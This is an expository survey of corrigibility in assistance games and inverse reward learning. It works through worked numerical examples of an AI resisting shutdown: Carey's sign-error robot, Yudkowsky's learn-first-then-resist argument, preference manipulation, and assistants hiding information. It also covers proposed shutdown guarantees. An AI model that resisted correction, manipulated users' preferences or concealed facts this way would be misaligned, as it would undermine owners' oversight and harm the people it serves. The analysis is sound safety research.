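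Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which an assistant is uncertain about the reward parameter θ, as the theory requires, but may have the wrong formula for turning θ into a reward. His numbers would fit a gardening robot that can hoe the weeds or spray them. Hoeing is worth 1 to every owner. Spraying is worth 2 to an owner who doesn't care about wild flowers (θ = 0) and −50 to one who loves them (θ = 1), so its reward is 2 − 52θ. The two kinds of owner are equally common. In one robot in ten, a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot doesn't know this could have happened. Once the robot has fetched the spray, the owner can order it to shut down, which is worth 0.

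Suppose a faulty robot works for an owner who loves wild flowers.

1. She orders it to hoe. By its formula, spraying is worth 2 or 54 depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so no owner it can imagine would prefer hoeing. It assumes that people occasionally pick an action at random, treats her order as one of these slips, and fetches the spray.
2. She orders it to shut down. That is worth 0 and spraying is worth at least 2, so it treats this order as a slip too.
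3. It sprays, and she loses 50.

The robot may be unsure about θ the whole time, but spraying is the better choice under both values of θ, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to stop. Learning more wouldn't give it one either, because even if it became certain that she loves wild flowers, it would value spraying at 54.

This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 95%, they contribute 1.45, so the average is −1.05 and nobody should want the robot. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, an owner can tell it to hoe and shut it down if it fetches the spray. Working robots then yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

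The hard-coded order works only if the robot can't avoid receiving it. When Carey adds a route to the same reward that bypasses the point where the owner can give the order, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down as well, so they do nothing useful. Carey also tries setting the shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot would receive by continuing. Whether the robot avoids the button then depends on minor details, such as whether it can use the button's parts for something else.

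Milli and colleagues had proposed a test that might catch such errors, in which the assistant obeys for a fixed number of steps and then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted the orders well. Carey answered with an example of an assistant that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because it gives both actions the same label, it predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant can ignore the order to shut down forever.

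Carey chose the 10% and the −50, so his games show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. Someone would probably notice a reversed sign in the first few gardens. He argued that an error in the prior or the discount factor could do the same damage, and that designers would have to rely on many approximations because no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. The theorems guarantee obedience only if the designers get all of these right, in which case they would have little need for the switch.

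### Learning first and deferring never

Yudkowsky's argument, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, doesn't depend on a bug of this kind. He grants that the assistant is unsure which of several possible rewards is right and believes that people know. Suppose there are three. The assistant starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, so it infers that the first is wrong. It could now pursue the second, the third or a mix of the two, or let the programmers switch it off. People may be less competent than the assistant, but they will pursue the right reward, so being switched off can be the best option.

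Yudkowsky then adds an option to the original game. The assistant can avoid being switched off, study people until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then pursue whatever it concludes they want.

Suppose an assistant considers two possible rewards equally likely, and giving people exactly what they want is worth 1. If it picks one reward and acts now, its expected value is 0.5. If it lets people switch it off, they achieve 0.6 by themselves. If these were the only choices, it would defer. But if it can find out which reward is right, losing 0.05 of the value in the process, then learning first and acting afterwards is worth 0.95. It therefore resists being switched off even while it is still uncertain, because it can foresee that it will know enough later.

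*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why machines might treat human overrides as a cost, calls calibrated uncertainty the best reply to its thesis, but adds that an assistant's deference depends on where else it can get the information it would get from the human. The off-switch paper had already acknowledged that another source of information could reduce deference.

Yudkowsky argues that preventing the assistant from ever learning people's true reward by watching them would also remove its reason to defer. The assistant accepts being switched off because it believes that what people do afterwards will suit their true reward. Leaving matters to them has no particular advantage unless their behaviour follows that reward closely, and if it does, the assistant can learn the reward from their behaviour.

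If the assistant's model is right, resisting is good for its owner too, since she gets 0.95 instead of 0.6. But the 0.95 is the assistant's own estimate, and if her real reward is not among those it considers, the result may be worth nothing to her. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a comic version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A machine believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for the colour. They tell it "red", and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The machine was really uncertain about the colour and wanted to learn it, but this did not protect them.

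### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thought the argument misunderstood his proposal. He argued that a machine could be certain of such a terrible objective only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. Designers should instead start the machine with a weak prior, which spreads probability over a very wide range of rewards. The machine would then act cautiously, ask permission and observe more as it slowly converged on the right reward.

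Yudkowsky answered that a machine's resistance to correction does not depend on certainty. A machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, and it can predict that this will happen. The assistant that expects 0.95 supports his argument, since it resists at even odds. But Russell's point affects what happens afterwards, because a machine with a weak prior is more likely to finish learning near the truth.

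Russell also returned to the off-switch game. The assistant can announce any action, including "do nothing, keep observing", and wait for approval. If the human might object, perhaps because the assistant is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask her. Russell saw no problem if its observation is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky did not answer this point directly in the published exchange, but his argument suggests a reply. The danger is what the assistant will do after it finishes observing, and an assistant that keeps running to observe has already refused to be switched off. It also judges the observation to be harmless using the very model that people want to correct.

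Russell's third reply was that the human could still benefit if the prior excluded her true reward but included a close approximation. If a machine maximising that approximation gave her at least 99.9% of what she could have had, she would still do far better than by her own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that any rule anyone knows how to write down would lead the machine to a reward so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

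Russell and Yudkowsky were assuming errors of very different sizes. In the news-feed example, the system should maximise ln e + ln a, where e is engagement and a is accuracy. If the system's weights are 1.001 and 0.999 instead of both being 1, the reader loses about a millionth of a unit, but the loss has no limit if the system leaves accuracy out. Russell defined his 0.1% by the outcome, so he had already assumed that the machine's error was harmless. Yudkowsky asserted that it would be harmful, and his evidence was mainly that every rule proposed so far had failed under scrutiny.

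One of MIRI's objections to assistance games was that learning values only replaces the problem of writing the values correctly with the problem of writing the learning rule correctly. Russell compared this to complaining about someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in his head but writes down a correct method for finding it. Yudkowsky conceded that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and that looking for one is progress. But he thought it was progress towards a machine that people could safely leave running without an off switch, and that a machine with an error in its learning rule would not let anyone correct it.

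Alexander did not take a side. He wrote that Yudkowsky is right if the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. Carey's faulty robot already has such a model, and no order from its owner will correct it. The open question is therefore how often a carefully designed machine would get into this state and how much harm it would then do, which neither man offered a way to measure.

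Paul Christiano discussed the matter with Russell and understood him to hold an intermediate position. Russell accepted that learning human values might be hard in the limit, when a machine has all the evidence it could ever collect. But he hoped that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that the best available prior would always be good enough for the machines of the day. Christiano found this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI took over much of the research in cognitive science. He thought fully updated deference was a good argument that uncertainty doesn't let anyone avoid the hard part of learning values, which many researchers had wanted corrigibility in order to avoid.

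### Shah's defence and a survey at CHAI

Rohin Shah thinks it is fine for an assistant to refuse some shutdown requests, just as good parents would not act on a furious toddler's wish that they were dead. He also thinks it is fine for an assistant to eventually settle on one reward. In his view, people distrust machines with a fixed reward because they expect the designers to have left something out, whereas a good assistant would first spend a very long time learning what the reward should include.

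He supports this by calculating that a machine with a billion years ahead of it would lose only a millionth of its time by spending a thousand years on a single question. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer would double the value of everything the machine does afterwards. Such a machine would be unlikely to rush into making red paperclips just because someone had named a colour.

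All of this assumes that the designers have correctly specified the possible rewards and how human behaviour depends on them. Shah says nobody knows how to do this, and he values assistance games as a description of what people should want from a machine. He also concedes that their safety margins may be very narrow, since a slightly wrong model of behaviour might produce a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful machine pursuing that reward might cause a catastrophe. He isn't sure that it would, because people give a machine an enormous amount of evidence that they don't want to be killed, and it would take a strange error to miss it. But he agrees that the lack of a dependable off switch narrows the margins further.

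Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student at CHAI with Russell as one of his advisers, sided more with Yudkowsky. He wrote that the method fails when the prior or the update rule is wrong, which he thought very likely, and that this is exactly when people want the machine to accept correction. According to Chan, another student had informally surveyed CHAI's graduate students and found that two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell.

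Russell's own centre leaned this way, but the survey is weak evidence about who was right. Chan reported it second-hand, without the wording of the question or the number of replies. CHAI had about thirty graduate students and postdoctoral researchers that year, so two-thirds can't have been more than about twenty people. Chan estimated that fewer than half of CHAI's people focused on the risks of very advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games, which is less than one in eight overall. He also thought that the two sides had often talked past each other and that Russell's real views were subtler than the exchange suggested. The survey does show that doubts about the central safety claim were common among people who knew the work well.

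### Guarantees that need less to be right

Carey ended his paper by asking for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The machine would need to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. He thought such a system could probably still fit within the assistance-game framework. Most later proposals kept much less of the framework than he expected.

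The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower problem than corrigibility. He wants a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job competently. He proved that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses the button will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much this shows about catastrophic risk. One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. He suggests that a machine could likewise have preferences that depend on what people have asked for.

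Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is instead to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last the same time. Such an agent might prefer a well-spent week to a badly spent one, but it would have no preference between a week and a day. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent then ignores how likely it is to run for any particular length of time. Suppose disabling the shutdown button takes an hour. The agent would then get less done whether it ran for a day or a week. Disabling the button would make the longer run more likely, but the agent gives that no weight, so it leaves the button alone.

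A gardening robot with these preferences and a sign error would still spray the flowers if nobody stopped it, but it would have no reason to spend effort keeping its owner from pressing the button. The designers don't need to know what she wants, but they do need training to produce the right pattern of preferences, and that pattern must hold reliably in situations the training didn't cover. Nothing in the proposal comes from assistance games, since it has no human player, no shared reward and no belief about θ.

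Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further by proposing a machine whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could build it with ordinary reinforcement learning and that it would give early warning of dangerous abilities. They have to answer the old worry that it will manipulate people into shutting it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts whatever goal the designers have chosen into one that leads the machine to accept shutdown. Its method meets four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, and an extension meets the fifth, which requires any new systems the machine builds to obey the button too. In principle, the starting goal could be the assistant's goal in an assistance game, but the willingness to shut down would come from the conversion.

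*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) still uses the off-switch game as a setting. It gives the machine five rewards, in order of priority, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The machine maximises a weighted sum in which the top reward outweighs anything it could gain from the lower ones. If the task is worth between −10 and 10, for example, the weights could be 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval then loses the machine 86 points on the first reward. The most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits.

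Nayebi's machine waits because its designer has made waiting valuable, so it keeps waiting even when it has nothing left to learn or the human makes mistakes. This answers the problem of fully updated deference within a single round. It also protects the flower-lover from a sign error in the task reward, provided that she refuses permission to spray. A sign error in the reward for waiting would be as bad as ever, because the machine would then be rewarded for bypassing her. The designers therefore still have to specify something exactly right, but "wait for approval" is much simpler to specify than everything a person values.

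The guarantee for longer games is far weaker, and too weak for a machine that works for hours at a time. Nayebi requires certain safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward, where γ is the discount factor. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and the sum is always more than four and a half times that weight. The condition therefore fails unless γ is below 0.1, so the machine must value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Over ten steps, the bound on the chance of failure also multiplies any errors in learning and planning, measured against those margins, by more than a billion.

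Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the most from the original programme. Their assistant still learns the human's preferences from her choices and still defers when it is uncertain about them. Her preferences also cover shutdown and depend on what she has just said, so if she says "shut down", she prefers that the assistant shut down. Any finite penalty for ignoring her can be too small. If the penalty is 100, an assistant that expects a reward of 101 from finishing the task will finish it. They therefore give the instruction absolute priority, so that no error in the task reward, however large, can outweigh it. The assistant compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

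Giving obedience absolute priority still leaves the assistant to decide what counts as disobeying. In 2015 Soares and colleagues warned against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because a machine with an incentive to keep running has a reason to search for harmful actions that the penalties don't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. Benavoli and colleagues' assistant has less reason than most to search for such actions, since it is trying to serve the human's preferences, but the warning still applies if it has learned the wrong ones.

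## The objection that people have no fixed reward to learn

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine would ever find a person's true reward, but their argument took for granted that she has one. So does the mathematics. The 2016 game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues makes five assumptions about people:

- There is only one human.
- Her reward parameter θ never changes.
- She knows θ exactly from the first move.
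- The assistant knows the rule by which θ leads to her behaviour.
- She and the assistant both see everything else that matters.

The 2016 paper suggested a version in which the machine serves several people with competing objectives. Researchers, many of them at Berkeley, have since tried dropping each assumption, usually one at a time. But the original assumptions are still common. In Lazarski and Fisac's block game of July 2026, for example, the human knows her objective and both players know the prior.

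### Opposite rewards, identical behaviour

The rule that links wants to actions is the hardest assumption to replace, because an assistant can't discover the right rule just by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The assistant sees only the behaviour. Take the man who keeps buying cigarettes. At least four combinations explain what he does:

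| Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the rewards are |
| −1 | 1 | Aims for the higher reward but gives in to cravings |

All four explanations predict the same purchases, but an assistant acting on the first would keep him supplied, while one acting on the fourth would help him stop. The usual ambiguity in IRL, where several rewards fit a rational person's behaviour, shrinks as the machine observes that person in more environments. That need not help here, because a planner can specify his behaviour in every environment.

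Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, also fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the behaviour. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
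2. A programmer who has the behaviour needs only a few more lines to write a trivial explanation of it, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The first three rows of the table are all of this kind, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing the sign of a reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing. Every explanation therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.

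The fourth row needs more information, such as how strong the cravings are and what sets them off. Armstrong and Mindermann think any realistic account of a person will be complicated in this way. One of their examples is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A realistic planner would have to specify how large the effect is, and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

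This part of the argument is qualitative, and the formal part assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character long. The third step is still hard to escape, even by asking the man what he wants. Speech is also behaviour, so a planner that always does the opposite of what he wants would also make him say the opposite.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation, and that designers will have to build similar "normative assumptions" into machines. One such assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which makes them more likely to choose better options. This rules out the second row, but it also rules out the fourth, which probably describes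 many smokers correctly. The argument doesn't refute assistance games, because their designers always supply a rule of this kind, but it does mean that more of the same data won't correct a wrong rule that predicts behaviour well.

### How far a slightly wrong rule can mislead

A roughly correct rule still gives a roughly correct reward for some errors. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an assistant that has unlimited data and assumes a Boltzmann-rational human. If the only mistake is in β, which measures how reliably she chooses, the assistant still ranks all policies correctly. If she makes errors of some other kind, it still learns which policies are best, provided that she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, since the choice he makes most often is the wrong one.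 An assistant that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance for error.

The rule also contains a discount factor and a description of what her actions lead to. In 2022 Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either can give the learned reward the wrong best policies, but they presumed that a small error would do little damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) disproved this. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard rules can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one, which is an angle of 60 degrees if the two standardised rewards are drawn as arrows.

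For example, suppose the assistant believes that a woman's discount factor is 0.91 when it is really 0.9. One possible reward gives her 91 for entering the pantry, subtracts 9 for each extra step she stays there and subtracts 100 when she leaves. At a discount factor of 0.91, a visit is worth 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0, so her behaviour is no evidence against this reward, or against one a thousand times larger. But at her real discount factor, a visit in which she leaves at the next step is worth 91 − 90 = 1, or 1,000 in the larger version. The learned reward can then favour pantry visits over everything she cares about.

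An error about the results of her actions works the same way. A reward of 100 for heads and −100 for tails averages 0 per toss if the coin is fair, but 2 if heads comes up 51% of the time.

Skalse and Abate's third result is that opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. At β = 1, someone who values coffee above tea by 0.01 picks coffee 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the model is enough to mistake one for the other. This hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but someone who cares a hundred times as much and chooses a hundred times less reliably (β = 0.01) would behave in exactly the same way, and the mistake would matter a great deal to her.

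These are worst cases. A prior that makes enormous rewards for visiting pantries very unlikely would deal with the first example. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their results, but the set still has to contain the true reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong et al., 2022) also proves that a tiny error in the human model can cause a large error in the reward. It then adds assumptions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model's error. In the paper's experiments, across several human biases and environments, the inferred reward improved consistently as the human model did. Skalse and Abate object that the proof of this limit requires a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and a technical condition that nobody has shown to be typical. The experiments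 are still a good reason to think that work on better human models will improve reward inference.

Later results help most when a person's mistakes make them seem to want something slightly different. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some reward close to the true one explains an expert's behaviour, and proves that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour would, apart from estimation error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that data from sufficiently different environments can guarantee such transfer even if the reward remains ambiguous. Neither result would help with the smoker, because the reward that best explains his behaviour is far from his own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*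 (2025) points out that an algorithm given the wrong model of how someone decides will still return a definite reward, which may not be that person's.

The obvious repair is a more accurate rule for how people act on their preferences. Evans and co-workers, in work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to solve assistance games without assuming that the human is rational. Someone still has to specify how the person departs from rationality and which options she thinks she has. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that misspecifying those options can be catastrophic.

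### People who are still finding out what they like

An assistant can also fail because the person doesn't yet know her own reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, started from a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. She has to balance trying new arms against playing the best one so far. Chan and colleagues put an assistant between her and the machines. If the arms are four kinds of tea, each round goes like this:

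1. She asks for a tea, going by the cups she has had so far.
2. The assistant brews that tea or a different one.
3. She drinks it and finds out how good it is. The assistant never does.

If she already knew her favourite and only made random slips, the assistant could brew whichever tea she had requested most often. Its expected total regret, meaning the reward lost by not brewing the best tea every time, would stay below a fixed limit however many rounds they played. In the ordinary problem, where the player has to learn the payouts, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

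The same simple assistant can permanently keep a learner from discovering her favourite. Suppose she would like oolong best, but her first cup is bad and she goes back to breakfast tea. The assistant counts her requests, concludes that she prefers breakfast tea and brews nothing else. Chan and colleagues prove that in some such games the average loss per round never falls to zero. The assistant can avoid this by brewing each tea from time to time, whether or not she asks for it, and doing so less and less often as the game goes on. The pair will then settle on the best tea if she asks most often for whichever has been best on average.

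A person who learns well alone isn't always the easiest to help. Suppose someone asks for the same tea after a good cup and a random different one after a bad cup. On her own, she would keep abandoning her favourite. But each request reveals whether she liked the last cup, so an assistant can choose as well as if it had observed this directly. In simulations with four options and fifty rounds, a player using this strategy with a trained assistant had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across a range of strategies, those whose choices carried more information about the best option did better with assistance.

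The simulations also tested what happens when an assistant wrongly assumes that people already know what they like. One simulated learner nearly always picked whatever had done best so far. An assistant with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she knew her favourite lowered it by 3.95. The false assumption lowered reward for four of the five learning strategies. With the fifth, which other researchers use to model how people really behave in such tasks, it raised reward by 1.28, compared with 2.43 for the correct model. No people took part, so it isn't clear which result is closer to real life. Chan and colleagues also left out any lasting effects of a choice, such as using up the tea.

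*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to recover the reward itself from someone who is still learning, a question that earlier work on assisted bandits left open. It also points out that most models of human error assume a person's way of choosing stays the same over time.

### Changing the person instead of serving her

The tea drinker at least has a fixed taste to discover. Many tastes form as people live with things, and an assistant that chooses what someone reads, watches or eats will affect them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter it. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that restriction. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process,

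$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle,$$

in which the person's current θ can change over time, partly because of the assistant's actions. The same event can then have one reward under her present θ and another under a later one.

Suppose a week of documentaries is worth 3 to a woman and a week of short clips is worth 1. If she spends a week watching clips, however, she will come to love them, and from then on a week of clips will be worth 5 to her and a week of documentaries nothing. An assistant choosing what she watches for ten weeks has two obvious plans, all documentaries or all clips, and the value of each depends on whether it is judged by her original preferences or by those she would have after a week of clips.

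| Judged by | Ten weeks of documentaries | Ten weeks of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Her tastes in each week | 30 | 46 |
| The tastes of a clip-lover | 0 | 50 |

An assistant that maximises her total reward, scoring each moment by the preferences she has then, will give her clips, because changing her preferences earns more reward than satisfying her current ones. It will do this even if nobody programmed it to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods can systematically encourage this kind of influence when preferences change. A designer who assumes a fixed θ won't anticipate the problem, because the model can't represent a change in preferences.

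Judging every plan by her starting tastes would protect the documentaries, but would also stop the assistant from helping the smoker lose his desire for cigarettes or a bored teenager learn to enjoy opera. Judging by her final tastes permits any change that leaves her pleased with it. If both versions of her must approve, the assistant often can't do anything useful. Planning only one week ahead removes the incentive in this example, since documentaries are worth more in the first week, but a short-sighted assistant can't help with anything that takes months. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too averse to risk.

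The table also compares a 5 from one version of the woman with a 3 from another, as though both were on the same scale. Her choices show what she prefers at the time, but not that the clip-lover enjoys herself more than the documentary-lover does.

### Several people, and a reason to mislead

An assistant that serves more than one person has to compare their rewards, and they may try to influence the comparison. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that acts for several humans with different rewards and tries to maximise the total. For example, a robot might cook one dinner for two housemates, Ana and Ben. Curry is worth 10 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and pasta is worth 6 to Ana and 8 to Ben. The robot should cook pasta, which has a total of 14 against 13 for curry. But if Ana can convince it that pasta is worth nothing to her, it will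 cook curry, and she will gain 4 while Ben loses 5.

This is an old difficulty in voting theory. According to Gibbard's theorem, any procedure that chooses among three or more outcomes without using chance either follows one person's wishes alone or sometimes gives someone a reason to vote strategically. The theorem also applies to a robot that infers preferences from behaviour.

Behaviour has an advantage over a ballot because people may have to give up something they want in order to lie. In the game that Fickinger and colleagues call the "bandit apprentice", the humans first act for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for everyone. To pass as someone who dislikes pasta, Ana has to refuse it when she cooks for herself and there is no curry in the house. If she eats toast instead, which is worth 1 to her, she loses 5. She stands to gain 4 for each dinner the robot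 then cooks, so lying isn't worth it if the robot will cook only one dinner, but it is well worth it if the robot will cook for a month.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same year, proves a formal version of this. In games it calls "collegial", people obtain a large enough share of the total reward through their own work that their work reveals their preferences straightforwardly. But this condition is hardest to meet where assistants are most useful. If a robot does nearly all the cooking, for example, people have little to lose by misleading it.

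Even if the housemates are honest, no inference method can determine how to weigh their rewards against each other. The robot adds Ana's 10 to Ben's 3, but somebody had to choose a scale and decide to count their rewards equally. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

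The fifth assumption is that both players see everything except θ. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) shows that without this assumption, an assistant trying to maximise the human's reward can have good reasons to hide information from her, and identifies three such reasons.

Suppose an assistant knows that one of two flats is damp but has no way to tell the woman choosing between them. It can hide that flat's advertisement. If she understands the signal, she will take the other flat and be better off. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best assistant must sometimes interfere like this, even when the human plays optimally. In their experiments, interference let the assistant communicate what it knew but also hid useful information, which in this example might be the rent.

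An assistant can also hide information to learn what a person prefers. Suppose a shopper prefers either red or white wine, and getting the right colour is worth 2 to her. One bottle of each is on sale, and one is cheaper by an amount worth 5. If she sees the prices, she will always take the cheaper bottle, and the assistant will learn nothing about colour. If it hides the prices, she will choose by colour. Half the time she will pick the more expensive bottle and be worse off by 3, so her average loss is 1.5. But if the assistant will later choose ten bottles for her at equal prices, knowing the colour instead of guessing is worth 1 per bottle, or 10 in all. This reason to interfere disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference, or if she plays optimally, taking into account what it will learn from her choice.

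The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 chooses between two roads. The motorway is always better, by 1 on half of days and by 9 on the other half. If she sees the traffic report, she will take the wrong road 27% of the time on days when the difference is small, and almost never on the others. Her average loss is about 0.135. If the assistant hides the report, she will go by the average difference of 5, take the wrong road less than 1% of the time and lose only about 0.03 on average.

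Few people would want a machine to hide the traffic report from them for this reason. The benefit depends on the model's assumption that people grow careless when little is at stake, and an assistant that was wrong about this would hide useful facts for no benefit. Someone who caught it doing so couldn't tell from the act alone whether it was helping or deceiving her. The most attractive fix is better communication between the person and the assistant. This removes the reason to hide the prices, and if the assistant could mention the damp, it would have no reason to hide the flat. Garber and colleagues' off-switch problem similarly disappeared once the assistant could say which code it had.

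### Whether preferences are the right target

All these repairs assume that an assistant should satisfy people's preferences once it has worked out whose they are and how to infer them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject that idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that a ranking of outcomes leaves out most of what people mean when they call something cruel, fair or dignified. Giving each outcome a single number also leaves no room for the possibility that some values have no common measure. And expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

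"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social roles instead of people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a student may want only the answer to question four. A good tutor helps her work it out because that is what tutoring is for, and doesn't have to predict that she will be grateful later.

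A defender of assistance games can reply that θ is only a label for whatever the assistant should maximise. It can stand for the right standard for tutors just as well as for a student's tastes. The assistant starts uncertain about that standard and people provide evidence about it, so the same mathematics applies.

Much of the theory still applies if θ describes what good tutoring requires. An assistant that is unsure of this still has a reason to prefer actions that keep its options open, and to ask when the answer might change what it does, because the results on the value of information don't depend on what θ refers to. But the original game also assumed a human who knew θ, and this reply drops that assumption. In the off-switch game, deferring to the person was worth max(U, 0) because she decided according to U. If U measures good tutoring, the student is a poor judge of it, and an assistant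 that knew this would sometimes have reason to overrule her. It should defer to whoever judges best by the standard, perhaps her teacher, but the theory doesn't identify that person. The results on teaching change too, since no one involved may know the standard well enough to teach it.

The objection that some values have no common measure also stands, because R still assigns one number to each outcome. Benavoli and colleagues start with a single utility and then relax that assumption. This suggests that the framework could work without a single utility, although their assistant then can't always compare its options.

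The reply also makes the objective very general. If θ can stand for anything, telling a machine to maximise the reward θ defines excludes almost nothing. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial reward, which gives 1 for whatever the agent does, every behaviour is optimal. The best behaviour in an assistance game then depends on the prior over standards and on the rule for deciding whose words and actions count as evidence about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to settle these choices by negotiation. People could use an assistance game to express precisely what they have agreed, but not to reach the agreement.

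## Why language models were trained with reward models instead

Companies trained language models before anyone had settled whose preferences count or how to infer them. They paid people to compare answers, trained a network to predict the comparisons, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the network scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), keeps little of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had defined, but it shares some of the game's mathematics, as the researchers who first made it work with modern neural networks pointed out.

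### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots to do things that people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot practised, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise its predicted reward.
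2. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward model, which supplied the predictions, adjusted them to fit all the choices so far.

The third process needs a rule that links rewards to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the rule is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

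This is the same Boltzmann-rational model of human choice, applied to clips instead of drinks. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made more probable.

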